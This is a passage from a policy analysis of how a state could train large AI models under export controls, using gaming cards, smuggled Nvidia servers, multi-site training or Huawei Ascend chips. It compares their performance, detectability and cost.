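China then seems to have blocked the card. Customs officials added it to a list of banned goods on 15 May 2026, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Tom's Hardware in *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town*. The report was based on a document and two people with knowledge of the matter. But in early June the card maker Colorful launched new versions of the card and said that China had never banned it (Mujtaba, 2026, *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2*). Both accounts could be partly true, because a customs block on new imports would not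 necessarily stop companies from selling cards already in the country.

A ban would fit Beijing's wider effort to make AI companies buy domestic chips. It would also be an obstacle missing from IAPS's scenarios, in which limits on imports come from the United States and its allies. A Chinese state project could presumably get a customs exemption, so a ban would matter more to companies than to the government.

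Recent evidence on diversion shows that Chinese institutions want gaming cards, but it does not show a large stockpile. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, by C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, examined contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. It found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted US-designed chips, worth $1.7 million. Gaming cards appear in one of its examples, a tender not yet awarded in which Shanghai Maritime University sought ten RTX 4090s and two A800s for the remote control of a container terminal. Ten cards would equip a research group, though C4ADS points out that this university has supplied an institute belonging to a state-owned defence shipbuilder.

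In a much larger US case, federal agents arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian company, on 1 October 2026. *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (Justice Department, 2026) announced charges that he smuggled more than $300 million of servers to China. An FBI official said he had allegedly sold them to the Chinese government. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) says the servers in the indictment contained A100 and H100 chips and two gaming cards, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090. *RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named* (Connor, 2026) also reports that the case involves both gaming cards. A court has yet to test the allegations.

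It is unclear how many of the chips were gaming cards. If the whole $300 million had gone on H100 servers at the price in the known order, it would have bought about 8,500 chips, or about 1.3% of Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Gaming cards were shipped in servers, which suggests that some buyers wanted them for data-centre work. Most of the dates reported so far are too early for the RTX 5090. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* places the shipments in 2023 and 2024, before the card went on sale, but adds that prosecutors believe the conspiracy lasted until at least mid-August.

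A buyer who can smuggle in a data-centre chip such as an H100 also has little reason to take on the extra difficulty of using five RTX 5090s. IAPS expected demand for gaming cards to depend partly on how easily Chinese buyers could smuggle better chips or rent them abroad.

### Training at several sites

A government might prefer to split its hardware among several buildings, either because no single site has enough electricity or because one huge data centre would attract attention. This is difficult with ordinary training, because all the chips combine their adjustments after every batch. Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a way round this in *DiLoCo* (2023).

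Each site starts with an identical copy of the model and its own share of the training data. It trains alone for several hundred steps, then calculates how much its parameters have changed. The sites send one another these differences, average them and use the result to update the shared model. Every site then resumes training from the updated copy. In the original experiments, which used small models and eight groups of chips, exchanging updates every 500 steps produced a model as good as one trained with constant communication, with 500 times less traffic.

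Suppose two sites are training a model with 10 billion parameters, each step takes 10 seconds, and the connection between the sites carries one gigabit a second. The adjustments take up 20 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so sending them takes 160 seconds. The sites would spend only 6 percent of their time calculating if they exchanged adjustments after every step, but 97 percent if they exchanged them every 500 steps.

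Larger models need faster connections between sites. For a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, one set of differences takes up 5.6 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second line can carry in about seven and a half minutes. If the sites stopped to exchange differences after every hour of work, they would lose about 11 percent of their time. Developers can reduce this loss by compressing the differences or by continuing to train while they send them. A state that controls its own telecommunications network could also reserve faster lines.

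When sites communicate less often, their copies of the model drift further apart, and averaging those copies may improve the model less than the same amount of work done in step. Time spent calculating does not measure this penalty. A follow-up paper from Google, *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), found that the penalty shrank as models grew, in tests with up to 10 billion parameters. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to train at several sites, but a near-frontier model is far larger.

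Public training runs over the internet are still small. The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on one trillion tokens in late 2024, using up to 14 groups of eight H100s on three continents. The formula gives 6 × 10^22 FLOP for this run. According to the company's technical report, the chips spent 83 percent of their time calculating when the groups were on different continents and 96 percent when they were all in the United States.

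Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Its report, published in March 2026, claimed the record for this kind of run. The training works out to 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1. Participants could join and leave freely, and communication took up only about 6 percent of the time. A run of 10^25 FLOP would still be 21 times as large as Covenant-72B's, and K3's was probably about 50 times as large.

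Both projects used data-centre chips, so neither shows that gaming cards would do as well. INTELLECT-1 never used more than 112 chips at once, and Covenant-72B used a couple of hundred most of the time. Their small scale may reflect the participants' resources more than the limits of the method. Nobody has publicly demonstrated training across ten sites with thousands of chips at each, but a government attempting it would have better network connections and more reliable partners than these volunteers had.

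Companies with private networks have already gone further. In its first Gemini technical report, from 2023, Google said it trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres, and outside estimates suggest the run used more than 10^25 FLOP. Google's own network was fast enough to keep the chips synchronised throughout. A wealthy government could copy this approach with good chips and sites a moderate distance apart. With gaming cards, it would face slow links both within each site and between sites.

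Most of the compute in an AI programme goes to jobs other than the final training run, and much of this work is easier to spread out. Many of the jobs are experiments small enough for one site. Some post-training also divides well. When a model is trained to reason, it generates many attempted solutions, a program scores them, and training favours the successful ones. Separate computers can generate these attempts. Prime Intellect trained the 32-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-2 this way in 2025, and volunteers could contribute gaming cards. A government with a mixed stock of hardware could therefore keep its best cluster for the final run and give much of the other work to weaker machines.

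### Could such a programme stay hidden?

At full load, 100,000 RTX 5090s would draw 57.5 megawatts. If the surrounding processors, memory and networking add 150 watts per card, and cooling and electrical losses add 30 percent to the total, the cluster would need about 94 megawatts, roughly as much as 80,000 American homes. Its rated speed would equal that of only about 21,000 H100s, which would themselves draw about a quarter of the gaming cards' 57.5 megawatts. This extra power demand makes a programme that uses cheap hardware easier to detect.

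A site of that size needs a large grid connection or its own generators. It turns nearly all of its electricity into heat, so it also needs cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. An analyst could also look for orders, payments and shipping records, and for engineers who disappear from ordinary research. Factories and ordinary data centres produce several of these signs too, so an analyst would have to combine them, because none alone proves that a building contains an AI cluster.

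Spreading the cards over many sites weakens the physical signs first. If the same cards were split among 20 sites, each site would draw less than 5 megawatts, comparable to a mid-sized factory, and would show little of interest in a satellite image. Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power is now in relatively few large data centres, which makes it easier to track. He considers training across small, unmonitored clusters one of the main ways round a limit on large training runs.

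He also describes possible responses. Internet providers could look for patterns of data transfer typical of training across sites, though a competent government might disguise them, and intelligence agencies could look for the programme directly. An international agreement might limit the total memory of any cluster that inspectors do not monitor. Limiting memory makes sense because, in the method described above, every site has to hold a complete copy of the model. With standard training, a model as large as K3 would need at least 1,400 RTX 5090s at each site. If developers learn to split one copy across distant sites without losing much speed, a memory limit will become less useful.

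Spreading hardware over many sites does less to hide how the government got it. Twenty sites need as many cards as one, plus more buildings, network equipment and staff. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, propose that governments track AI chips from the factory onwards while intelligence agencies look for anyone trying to evade the system. They accept that small amounts of unregistered computing would remain, but think this would probably not prevent control of the most powerful models. They also suggest consumer GPUs could probably be exempt. That seems reasonable for a few thousand cards, but a cluster of 100,000 would be well beyond what most people mean by small.

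Gaming cards are particularly hard to track because millions of ordinary people buy them. A data-centre chip usually goes to a company with a known address, whereas a card may pass through a distributor and a shop before anyone uses it. Technical checks on location may not help. Rajaraman and colleagues propose a radio inside the chip's package that would confirm where the chip is, but they intend it for data centres and business sites, and it could not track cards already sold. A training run of 40 to 95 days could also finish before investigators traced the hardware. In recent smuggling cases, Rajaraman and colleagues observe, investigators pieced the trail together from shipping and payment records months or years later.

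## What have weaker, domestically made chips achieved?

Chips designed in China avoid some of the weaknesses of gaming cards. They have data-centre memory and faster links, and a Chinese state project would not have to smuggle them in. The best known are Huawei's Ascend processors. The 910C combines two dies, each with about the power of a 910B, and the newer 950DT is the training version of Huawei's 950 series. The table compares them with Nvidia's B300.

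| | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Speed on 16-bit numbers, trillion FLOP per second | 376 | 752 | about 500 | 2,500 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 64 | 128 | 144 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4 | 8 |
| Can calculate in 8-bit floating point | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Most of these figures come from *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). The 950DT's memory figures come from *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026), published by the Russian technology site iXBT. The 950DT's 16-bit speed is based on Cunningham's estimate that Nvidia's chip is about five times as fast in that format.

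Until recently, Chinese developers rarely trained models on domestically made chips. Blablová and Rahman looked at 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90 percent of them on Western hardware. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware was Spark 3.5, from the speech-recognition company iFLYTEK, in January 2024.

Chips described as domestic can also contain foreign parts. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) reported in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that every Ascend 910B and 910C investigators had obtained by April 2025 contained dies made by TSMC in Taiwan. Huawei had bought the dies through another company, despite US sanctions, and much of its high-bandwidth memory came from Samsung. Early training runs on Ascend chips therefore show what Chinese engineers can do with weaker hardware, but not that Chinese factories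 could have supplied that hardware.

### Early claims and a reported failure

Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, claimed in 2025 that training on weaker chips could save money. Its paper *Every FLOP Counts* describes Ling-Plus, a mixture-of-experts model with 290 billion parameters, trained on several types of chip that Ant did not name. Bloomberg reported that they included Chinese chips from Alibaba and Huawei. Ant calculated that training on a trillion tokens cost 6.35 million yuan with high-performance chips and 5.08 million yuan with lower-specification ones, a saving of 20 percent. The saving depends on what Ant pays for each kind of chip. Using slower chips can be cheaper where Nvidia's best products are scarce and expensive, but it might not be at American prices.

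In *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), Huawei reported training a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend processors at 30 percent utilisation. Cunningham uses that utilisation figure in his estimates for Chinese clusters. The figure comes from the company that sells the chips, and its own engineers had tuned the software, so an ordinary customer might get lower utilisation.

DeepSeek apparently did much worse. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged the company to use Ascend chips for its next model, R2. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training, kept Huawei's for inference, and missed a planned May release. This account relies on unnamed sources, but Blablová and Rahman describe the same split between training and inference at ByteDance and Tencent,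 which planned to save their Nvidia chips for training.

### LongCat-2.0 and its unnamed chips

Meituan's LongCat-2.0, from June 2026, is the best evidence that Chinese hardware can handle a very large pre-training run, in this case of about 10^25 FLOP. Meituan says it trained the model on a cluster of more than 50,000 domestic chips, used no Nvidia AI chips, and never had to discard progress and restart from an earlier copy because the run had gone wrong. But no outsider has verified the run, and Meituan did not name the chip maker (The Decoder, *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*).

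Analysts disagree about which chip Meituan used. Meituan said that each one had less memory than an Nvidia H800, which has 80 gigabytes. Cunningham concludes that this rules out the 910C and points to the 910B or something similar. xyzlabs, in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, reports that Chinese commentators favour the 910C, partly because each of its dies has 64 gigabytes. Both could be nearly right if Meituan counted each die as a chip, in which case its 50,000 "chips" would be 25,000 complete 910Cs. The cluster's layout also hints at the 910C. Meituan grouped its machines into "superpods" of up to 48, and with the usual eight chips per machine, a full superpod would have 384 chips, the same as the number of 910Cs in Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system.

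Meituan's figures are at least consistent with one another. At launch, Meituan claimed to have steadily processed more than one trillion tokens a day, a rate that would finish 35 trillion tokens in about five weeks. With 48 billion active parameters, the standard formula gives 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP a day, or 67 trillion FLOP per second for each of 50,000 chips. That is 18 percent of the rating of a 910B or of one 910C die. xyzlabs relays a claim of more than 30 percent utilisation. If that is right, either the cluster made progress about 60 percent of the time or part of it was doing other work. Cunningham independently assumed 30 percent utilisation and availability of 40 to 75 percent, and estimated a run of 33 days. The account is therefore plausible, but most of the inputs come from Meituan.

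The finished model performs well below the frontier. LLMBase's *2.0*, which relays results from the testing company Artificial Analysis, gives LongCat-2.0 a score of 33.5 on that company's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports scores on the same index that summer of 56 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 55 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 44 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. LLMBase does not state which version of the index it used, so the gaps are approximate. A later listing by Opper, which sells access to models, scores LongCat-2.0 at 19.7 and ranks it 186th out of 633. The model's coding score is the same in both listings, so a change in the index probably explains most of the drop.

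Meituan reported that its model scored 88.9 percent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but Artificial Analysis measured 78 percent. Different test settings could explain some of the gap. TechRadar reports that Meituan accepts its model trails GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 overall.

The low scores are not obviously due to weak chips. DeepSeek V4 Pro has almost the same design on paper, with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, yet it scored about ten points higher. Differences in the two laboratories' data, post-training and experience could easily explain that gap. Slower hardware may still have contributed indirectly by leaving less time for experiments.

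### What did DeepSeek train on Huawei chips?

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026 and said it had optimised the model for Huawei's chips. Huawei said its chips were also used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*. Huawei did not say which part. In a New York Times report republished by The Business Times as *Chinese AI firms push beyond Nvidia as DeepSeek turns to Huawei*, two people in the semiconductor industry said DeepSeek had still relied on Nvidia chips for training.

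These accounts are compatible if DeepSeek did the pre-training on Nvidia chips and some of the post-training on Huawei's. Much of post-training is inference, so it suits Huawei's Ascend chips better than pre-training does. Cunningham judges that DeepSeek's reported 16,000 Huawei chips could plausibly handle its customers' requests and much of its post-training. He finds no proof that DeepSeek used them to pre-train V4.

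A separate team has claimed a harder kind of post-training on Huawei chips. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, cites the Shenzhen government as saying the team used 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. The team says it adjusted all the model's parameters, which requires the chips to synchronise their changes as they do in pre-training. But it started with a model that DeepSeek had already trained.

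DeepSeek's V5 model would be a much stronger test of domestic chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relayed a Chinese newspaper report of 3 November that cited several industry sources. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, adds that the 950 series would be the core hardware and full training would take place in 2027. A later Wall Street Journal article, carried by the Hindustan Times, says DeepSeek has already been training V5 on Ascend chips. The company may have started with trial runs, or one of the reports may be wrong about the schedule. DeepSeek has not commented, and there is no finished model to test.

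DeepSeek may also have little choice, because new US rules will close most Chinese laboratories' remote access to Nvidia chips abroad, which many had used for training, according to the same article. The article also reports that DeepSeek began limiting its chatbot in mid-November to free up computing power for training. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba said their research had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly because they lacked computing capacity. Success with V5 would show that Ascend chips can train a leading Chinese model, but DeepSeek could still have too few of them to work at the pace it wants.

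### How CloudMatrix 384 makes up for weak chips

Huawei compensates for its slower processors mainly by connecting more of them. CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs so that any two can exchange data quickly. Nvidia's comparable system, the GB200 NVL72, links 72 Blackwell chips. Each Ascend is about a third as fast as a Blackwell, but Huawei uses more than five times as many. Patel and colleagues calculate that CloudMatrix delivers 300 quadrillion 16-bit FLOP per second, almost twice as much as Nvidia's system, with 3.6 times the memory and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth.

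The size of the linked group matters because data travels much more slowly outside it. If all the experts of a mixture-of-experts model fit within one group of 384 chips, its tokens stay on the fast links. A cluster of ordinary eight-chip servers would have to send many of those tokens over the slower network between machines.

This design needs 6,912 optical transceivers, or 18 for every processor, to turn electrical signals into light and back again. Nvidia's 72 chips fit in a single cabinet, so short copper cables can connect them. Huawei's system fills 16 cabinets, 12 for processors and four for switches, and fast signals fade in copper over such distances. Nvidia once designed a similar system with 256 chips but decided not to sell it. Patel and colleagues attribute that decision to the system's cost, power use and unreliability, which came from the number of transceivers and a second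 layer of switches.

CloudMatrix 384 also draws 4.1 times as much power as Nvidia's system, or about 2.5 times as much per unit of rated computing performance. By Cunningham's figures, 16,000 chips in this arrangement need about 23 megawatts, so 50,000 would need about 72. Patel and colleagues argue that this matters little for China because it has enough electricity, but it would matter more for a government trying to hide its programme.

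### Does four to one hold?

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, reportedly told investors in July 2026 that his 16,000 Huawei chips were worth about 4,000 of Nvidia's newest ones. After a transcript of the meeting leaked, Cunningham tested this four-to-one ratio and found that it depends on the task.

For memory, the true ratio is about two to one. A B300 has exactly twice the capacity and twice the bandwidth of a 950DT.

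For inference, Cunningham estimates that three to five Huawei chips match one Nvidia chip. In his more detailed model, the GB300, Nvidia's server product built around the B300, produces only 2.9 to 3.3 times the output of a 950DT. Inference depends heavily on memory, where Huawei is strongest, so Liang's figure is reasonable here and may even understate the Huawei chips' performance. The 950DT uses about as much energy per token as the GB300 and about a third as much as the older 910C.

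DeepSeek now runs a live service on these chips. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that Ascend 950s handle large-scale user traffic for V4.1-Flash. The article's performance claims come from DeepSeek, but the company would have little reason to serve customers on hardware that did not work.

Cunningham estimates that matching one GB300 in training takes eight to ten Huawei chips. The difference in raw speed explains about half of this. For example, an Nvidia cluster with 40 percent utilisation and 90 percent availability would use 36 percent of its rated speed to train the model, while a Huawei cluster with 30 percent utilisation and 70 percent availability would use 21 percent. If each Nvidia chip were also five times as fast on paper, it would do 8.6 times as much useful work as a Huawei chip. If the Huawei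 cluster's availability were 57 percent, roughly the middle of Cunningham's range, the ratio would be more than ten.

These training ratios are estimates, since nobody has published a direct comparison of the two kinds of chip on the same large run. If they are right, Liang's 16,000 chips would match only 1,600 to 2,000 of Nvidia's in pre-training, which would help explain why DeepSeek kept using Nvidia hardware for it.

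### Why training suffers most

Training requires more communication between chips than inference does. When five Huawei chips replace one Nvidia chip, they have to split up work that the Nvidia chip would do internally and send one another the results. If each chip calculates for eight milliseconds and then waits two for data, it is busy 80 percent of the time. If the wait grows to six milliseconds, it is busy only 57 percent of the time. In training, the slowest chip also holds up all the others, whereas in inference a slow machine delays only the users it is serving.

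Limited memory makes this worse. At the standard 16 bytes per parameter, training a model the size of LongCat-2.0 takes about 26 terabytes of memory. That would fill 400 chips with 64 gigabytes each, but only 89 B300s. Meituan had to split the model and its data in six ways to make them fit, and called memory the main bottleneck. It says arranging the cluster in superpods raised training speed by about 30 percent.

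Failures also become more frequent as the number of chips grows. If each chip interrupts a run once every 1,000 days, and each interruption stops the whole cluster for ten minutes, a cluster of 10,000 chips would be interrupted ten times a day and would run about 93 percent of the time. A cluster of 50,000 would be interrupted 50 times a day and would run about 65 percent of the time. A government using weaker chips would face this problem even if its chips were as reliable as Nvidia's, because it would need more of them.

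Meituan says it cut its daily failure rate by more than 70 percent with software that detects faults, restarts the work automatically and can continue with fewer chips. In the example above, that would bring availability back to about 90 percent. But Meituan did not disclose the original failure rate, so the actual improvement in availability is unknown. A chip can also make an arithmetic error without stopping, and the error spreads to every copy of the model. Meituan guarded against this by making its calculations exactly repeatable, so engineers could run them twice and compare the results bit by bit.

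The 910C is also at a disadvantage because it does not support FP8, the 8-bit floating-point format DeepSeek uses for training. Halving the bits in each number roughly doubles a chip's speed and halves the memory the numbers need. For inference, DeepSeek has converted its finished models to INT8, which uses 8-bit whole numbers. This works because a finished model's parameters fall within a fairly narrow range. The adjustments made during training vary far more in size, and evenly spaced whole numbers would round many of the smallest to zero. A 910C therefore has to do most of its training in 16 bits. A B300 is 3.3 times as fast as a 910C in that format, and nearly seven times as fast if the B300 can switch to 8 bits while the 910C stays at 16.

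The 950 series should help because it supports FP8, an 8-bit number format. But the 950DT appears to be slower than the 910C on 16-bit numbers, so a developer gains speed from the newer chip only if 8-bit training works reliably despite the larger rounding errors.

Huawei's software is also less mature. Developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, which had a twelve-year head start on Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Blablová and Rahman report complaints that CANN crashes often and is poorly documented. They also report that Huawei sends its own engineers to major customers to adapt their training code. Training takes more software work than inference, which repeats a limited set of operations that engineers can each tune once. Training must also calculate adjustments to the model, exchange them between chips and recover from failures, and a new model design may need new code for all of these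 steps.

DeepSeek and Huawei released free software in September 2026 to narrow this gap. One library speeds up matrix multiplication, the main calculation in these models, and another moves tokens between experts on different chips. In one test, DeepSeek reached 99.8 percent of the 950DT's theoretical speed on 16-bit matrix multiplication, according to Mynavi News' *DeepSeek、Huawei Ascend向けAI基盤をオープンソース化。NVIDIA CUDA依存低減へ* (2026). That is impressive, but the test covered one operation under favourable conditions, and chips in a real run also spend time waiting for memory, other chips and repairs.

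TechRadar's *Huawei and DeepSeek release open source AI tools* adds that DeepSeek ran its published tests on a hardware kit that is not generally available, and that both libraries work only on the 950 series. Owners of older chips, who probably include Meituan, will not benefit. Huawei expects customers to use its systems widely for training in 2027. Better software could raise utilisation and availability, but even if both matched Nvidia's, a developer would need about five 950DTs to replace one GB300.

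## What would it cost, and how long would it take?

A developer that needs eight or ten chips in place of one can still save money if those chips are cheap enough. One way to check is to calculate the cost of a single training run from its total FLOP.

### One run, from start to finish

Take a run the size of Kimi K3's, about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, on 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs. Each chip performs about 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, half the 8-bit speed that Epoch AI lists. At full speed the cluster would finish in 11 days. Suppose instead that utilisation is 30 percent, as Huawei reported for its own Pangu model, and availability is 75 percent:

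days = 2.4 × 10^25 ÷ (50,000 × 5 × 10^14 × 0.30 × 0.75 × 86,400) ≈ 49

Cunningham also estimates that it would take 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146. The central estimate is somewhat optimistic, because he considers a range of 40 to 75 percent for the availability of Chinese clusters.

He estimates that 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s would need around five days. The formula gives six days at 40 percent utilisation and 90 percent availability. The calculations below use six days, which is more favourable to Huawei. On that basis, one GB300 is equivalent to eight 950DTs, the low end of his estimate for training.

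A government can use fewer chips if it is willing to wait longer. Cunningham calculates that about 81,000 950DTs would finish the run in 30 days and about 27,000 would finish it in 90. But a run the size of Grok 4's, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would take 50,000 950DTs 1,029 days, or nearly three years, while 50,000 GB300s would need a little over four months. A government that wanted a near-frontier model this large could not wait nearly three years and would have to buy more chips.

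### What the chips cost

The cost of the chips for a given deadline follows from the same quantities:

chip cost = price per chip × total FLOP ÷ (rated FLOP per second × utilisation × availability × seconds until the deadline)

Epoch AI found no authoritative price for the 950DT and assumed about $20,000, compared with roughly $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, the chip inside the GB300. At those prices, the 50,000 Ascends would cost $1 billion. The 6,250 Nvidia chips needed to finish in the same 49 days would cost $250 million, or $200 million if Cunningham's five-day estimate is right. Using Huawei's chips would therefore cost four or five times as much.

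Huawei has since raised its prices. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company was quoting more than 250,000 yuan for a 950DT, 20 to 50 percent more than two months earlier (Mint's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*). The 250,000 yuan is equal to $37,255, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Bloomberg's source said the chip was comparable to Nvidia's B200, according to *Huawei-Aktie* on the German site finanzen.net. At the new price, 50,000 Ascends cost about $1.9 billion, more than seven times as much as the Nvidia chips at Epoch AI's price.

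The rise comes largely from high-bandwidth memory. Reuters' sources said Chinese chipmakers have relied more on the grey market since Washington tightened its memory controls in December 2024, and that they pay several times what buyers elsewhere pay. The controls therefore raise the price of China's own chips as well as Nvidia's.

The table applies the formula to five kinds of hardware. The assumed utilisation and availability are 30 and 75 percent for both Ascend chips, 40 and 90 percent for Nvidia's data-centre chips, and 20 and 70 percent for gaming cards.

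| Hardware | Price per chip | Days for a K3-size run on 50,000 chips | Chips to finish that run in 49 days | Cost of those chips | Chips for a Grok 4-size run in 180 days | Cost of those chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | $37,300 | 49 | 50,000 | $1.9 billion | 286,000 | $10.6 billion |
| Ascend 910C | $16,400 | 33 | 33,000 | $0.5 billion | 190,000 | $3.1 billion |
| GB300, bought lawfully outside China | $40,000 | 6 | 6,250 | $0.25 billion | 36,000 | $1.4 billion |
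| B300, smuggled into China | $375,000 | 6 | 6,250 | $2.3 billion | 36,000 | $13.4 billion |
| RTX 5090 gaming card | $2,000 | 189 | 191,000 | $0.4 billion | 1.1 million | $2.2 billion |

The prices are not strictly comparable. The smuggled chip's price is an eighth of the price of a complete server, so it includes processors, ordinary memory and casing that the other prices leave out. The gaming card's price is Nvidia's launch price, and buyers in China probably pay more. *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, by Thubron, cites a Financial Times report that the price of a related workstation card, the RTX PRO 6000, rose in China from about 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000 in the first half of 2026. If the RTX 5090's price rose as steeply, the 191,000 cards would cost about $1 billion.

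The older Ascend 910C is far cheaper to train on than its successor, the 950DT, because it is faster on 16-bit numbers and costs less than half as much. Even if the two chips are about equal in training, as Cunningham's model assumes, 50,000 910Cs would cost $820 million, less than half the price of the newer chips. Training in 8 bits can double the 950DT's speed, but a K3-size run would still cost $930 million, and Nvidia's chips would gain too. A government looking only at cost would therefore buy 910Cs while Huawei still had them. Supplies may not last long, because Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign memory used in them to run out in 2026.

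### What smugglers charge

In July 2025, a smuggled server with eight Nvidia B200 chips cost 3 to 3.5 million yuan in China, about 50 percent more than in the United States, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*. A government could easily have paid that premium. By April 2026, a server with eight B300 chips cost about 7 million yuan, or $1 million, compared with $550,000 in the United States, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. Reuters' sources blamed the high price on a crackdown on smuggling, including the prosecution in March of a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro.

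The price then tripled. Resellers told the South China Morning Post in late 2026 that the same server had held at about 22 million yuan, or $3 million, for several weeks (Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026)). eTeknix's *Nvidia B300 Servers Banned in China Are Being Sold Openly* describes a similar offer to journalists who visited a market in Shenzhen. The two sources imply different premiums because they give different US prices. The Chinese price is 2.5 to 4 times Freedom Bunker's US figure of $770,000 to $1.2 million, and five or six times eTeknix's figure of $500,000 to $600,000.

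The 781 servers needed for the 49-day run would have cost about $0.8 billion in April and $2.3 billion by December. Part of the increase came after a US rule of 16 November cut Chinese firms off from the best Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, so more buyers were competing for hardware inside China.

Freedom Bunker calculates that $3 million, the price of a smuggled B300 server, would rent one in the United States around the clock for about six years, and concludes that nobody would pay that much unless they could get no other compute. Huawei's prices suggest a less drastic explanation, that buyers are paying about what equivalent Chinese chips would cost. Eight of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs, which do about as much training as one B300, cost $298,000, and the rest of their server might add a quarter, for a total of about $373,000. One B300's share of a smuggled server costs $375,000. The match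 is this close partly by luck, because the eight-to-one ratio is an estimate. But a Chinese buyer who needs to train a model has little reason to refuse a smuggled B300 that costs less than the Ascends needed to replace it.

The smuggled chip is much worse value for inference. Cunningham estimates that one GB300 produces about as much output as three 950DTs, which together cost roughly $140,000, including their share of a server. It therefore makes financial sense for a Chinese laboratory to keep its Nvidia chips for training and serve its users on Huawei chips.

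### Networks, buildings, electricity and staff

Chips are the largest expense, but using weaker chips also raises most of the other expenses. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) uses Epoch AI's data on 41 training clusters to estimate that servers account for 71 percent of a typical cluster's cost, the network between them for 19 percent and energy for 10 percent. IFP also assumes that each chip needs about the same amount of network equipment whatever its speed. If so, replacing each fast chip with eight slow ones multiplies the cost of the network by about eight.

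The next table extends the K3-size example to a whole programme, with one cluster running for a year. The final run would take 49 days, or 13 percent of the year, which is close to the share of compute spending that Denain and Wu found went to final runs at OpenAI and Z.ai. The server and network figures follow IFP's ratios, under which a server costs about a quarter more than the chips in it. The figures for buildings ($10 million per megawatt of computing equipment) and staff (500 people at $300,000 a year each) are assumptions.

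| Billions of dollars | 50,000 Ascend 950DTs | 6,250 GB300s bought lawfully | 6,250 smuggled B300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers, including chips | 2.33 | 0.31 | 2.34 |
| Network | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Buildings, power supply and cooling | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Electricity for a year | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Staff for a year | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Total | 3.9 | 0.7 | 2.7 |

A government that used Ascend 950DTs would pay nearly six times as much as one that could buy Nvidia's chips freely. Using smuggled Nvidia chips would cost over $1 billion less than using Ascends. The servers cost the same, but the smuggled chips need less network equipment and space. The total for lawfully bought Nvidia chips is the most sensitive to price. If a B300 server costs $770,000 to $1.2 million in the United States, as Freedom Bunker reports, the lawful programme would cost $1 billion to $1.3 billion, and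 the Ascend programme would cost three to four times as much.

Gaming cards lose most of their price advantage once the other costs are included. IAPS, which found the cards such good value, compared only the processors. IFP's prices for the H20 imply that the rest of a data-centre server costs about $58,000 for every eight chips, or $7,250 per chip. Servers of that quality for 191,000 cards would cost $1.4 billion, nearly four times as much as the cards themselves at their launch price. The cards and their host machines would draw about 139 megawatts, so the buildings would cost another $1.4 billion on the same assumption as in the table. The total exceeds $3 billion, excluding network equipment. The government could save money with cheaper host computers and a slower network, but that would probably push utilisation below 20 percent and require more cards.

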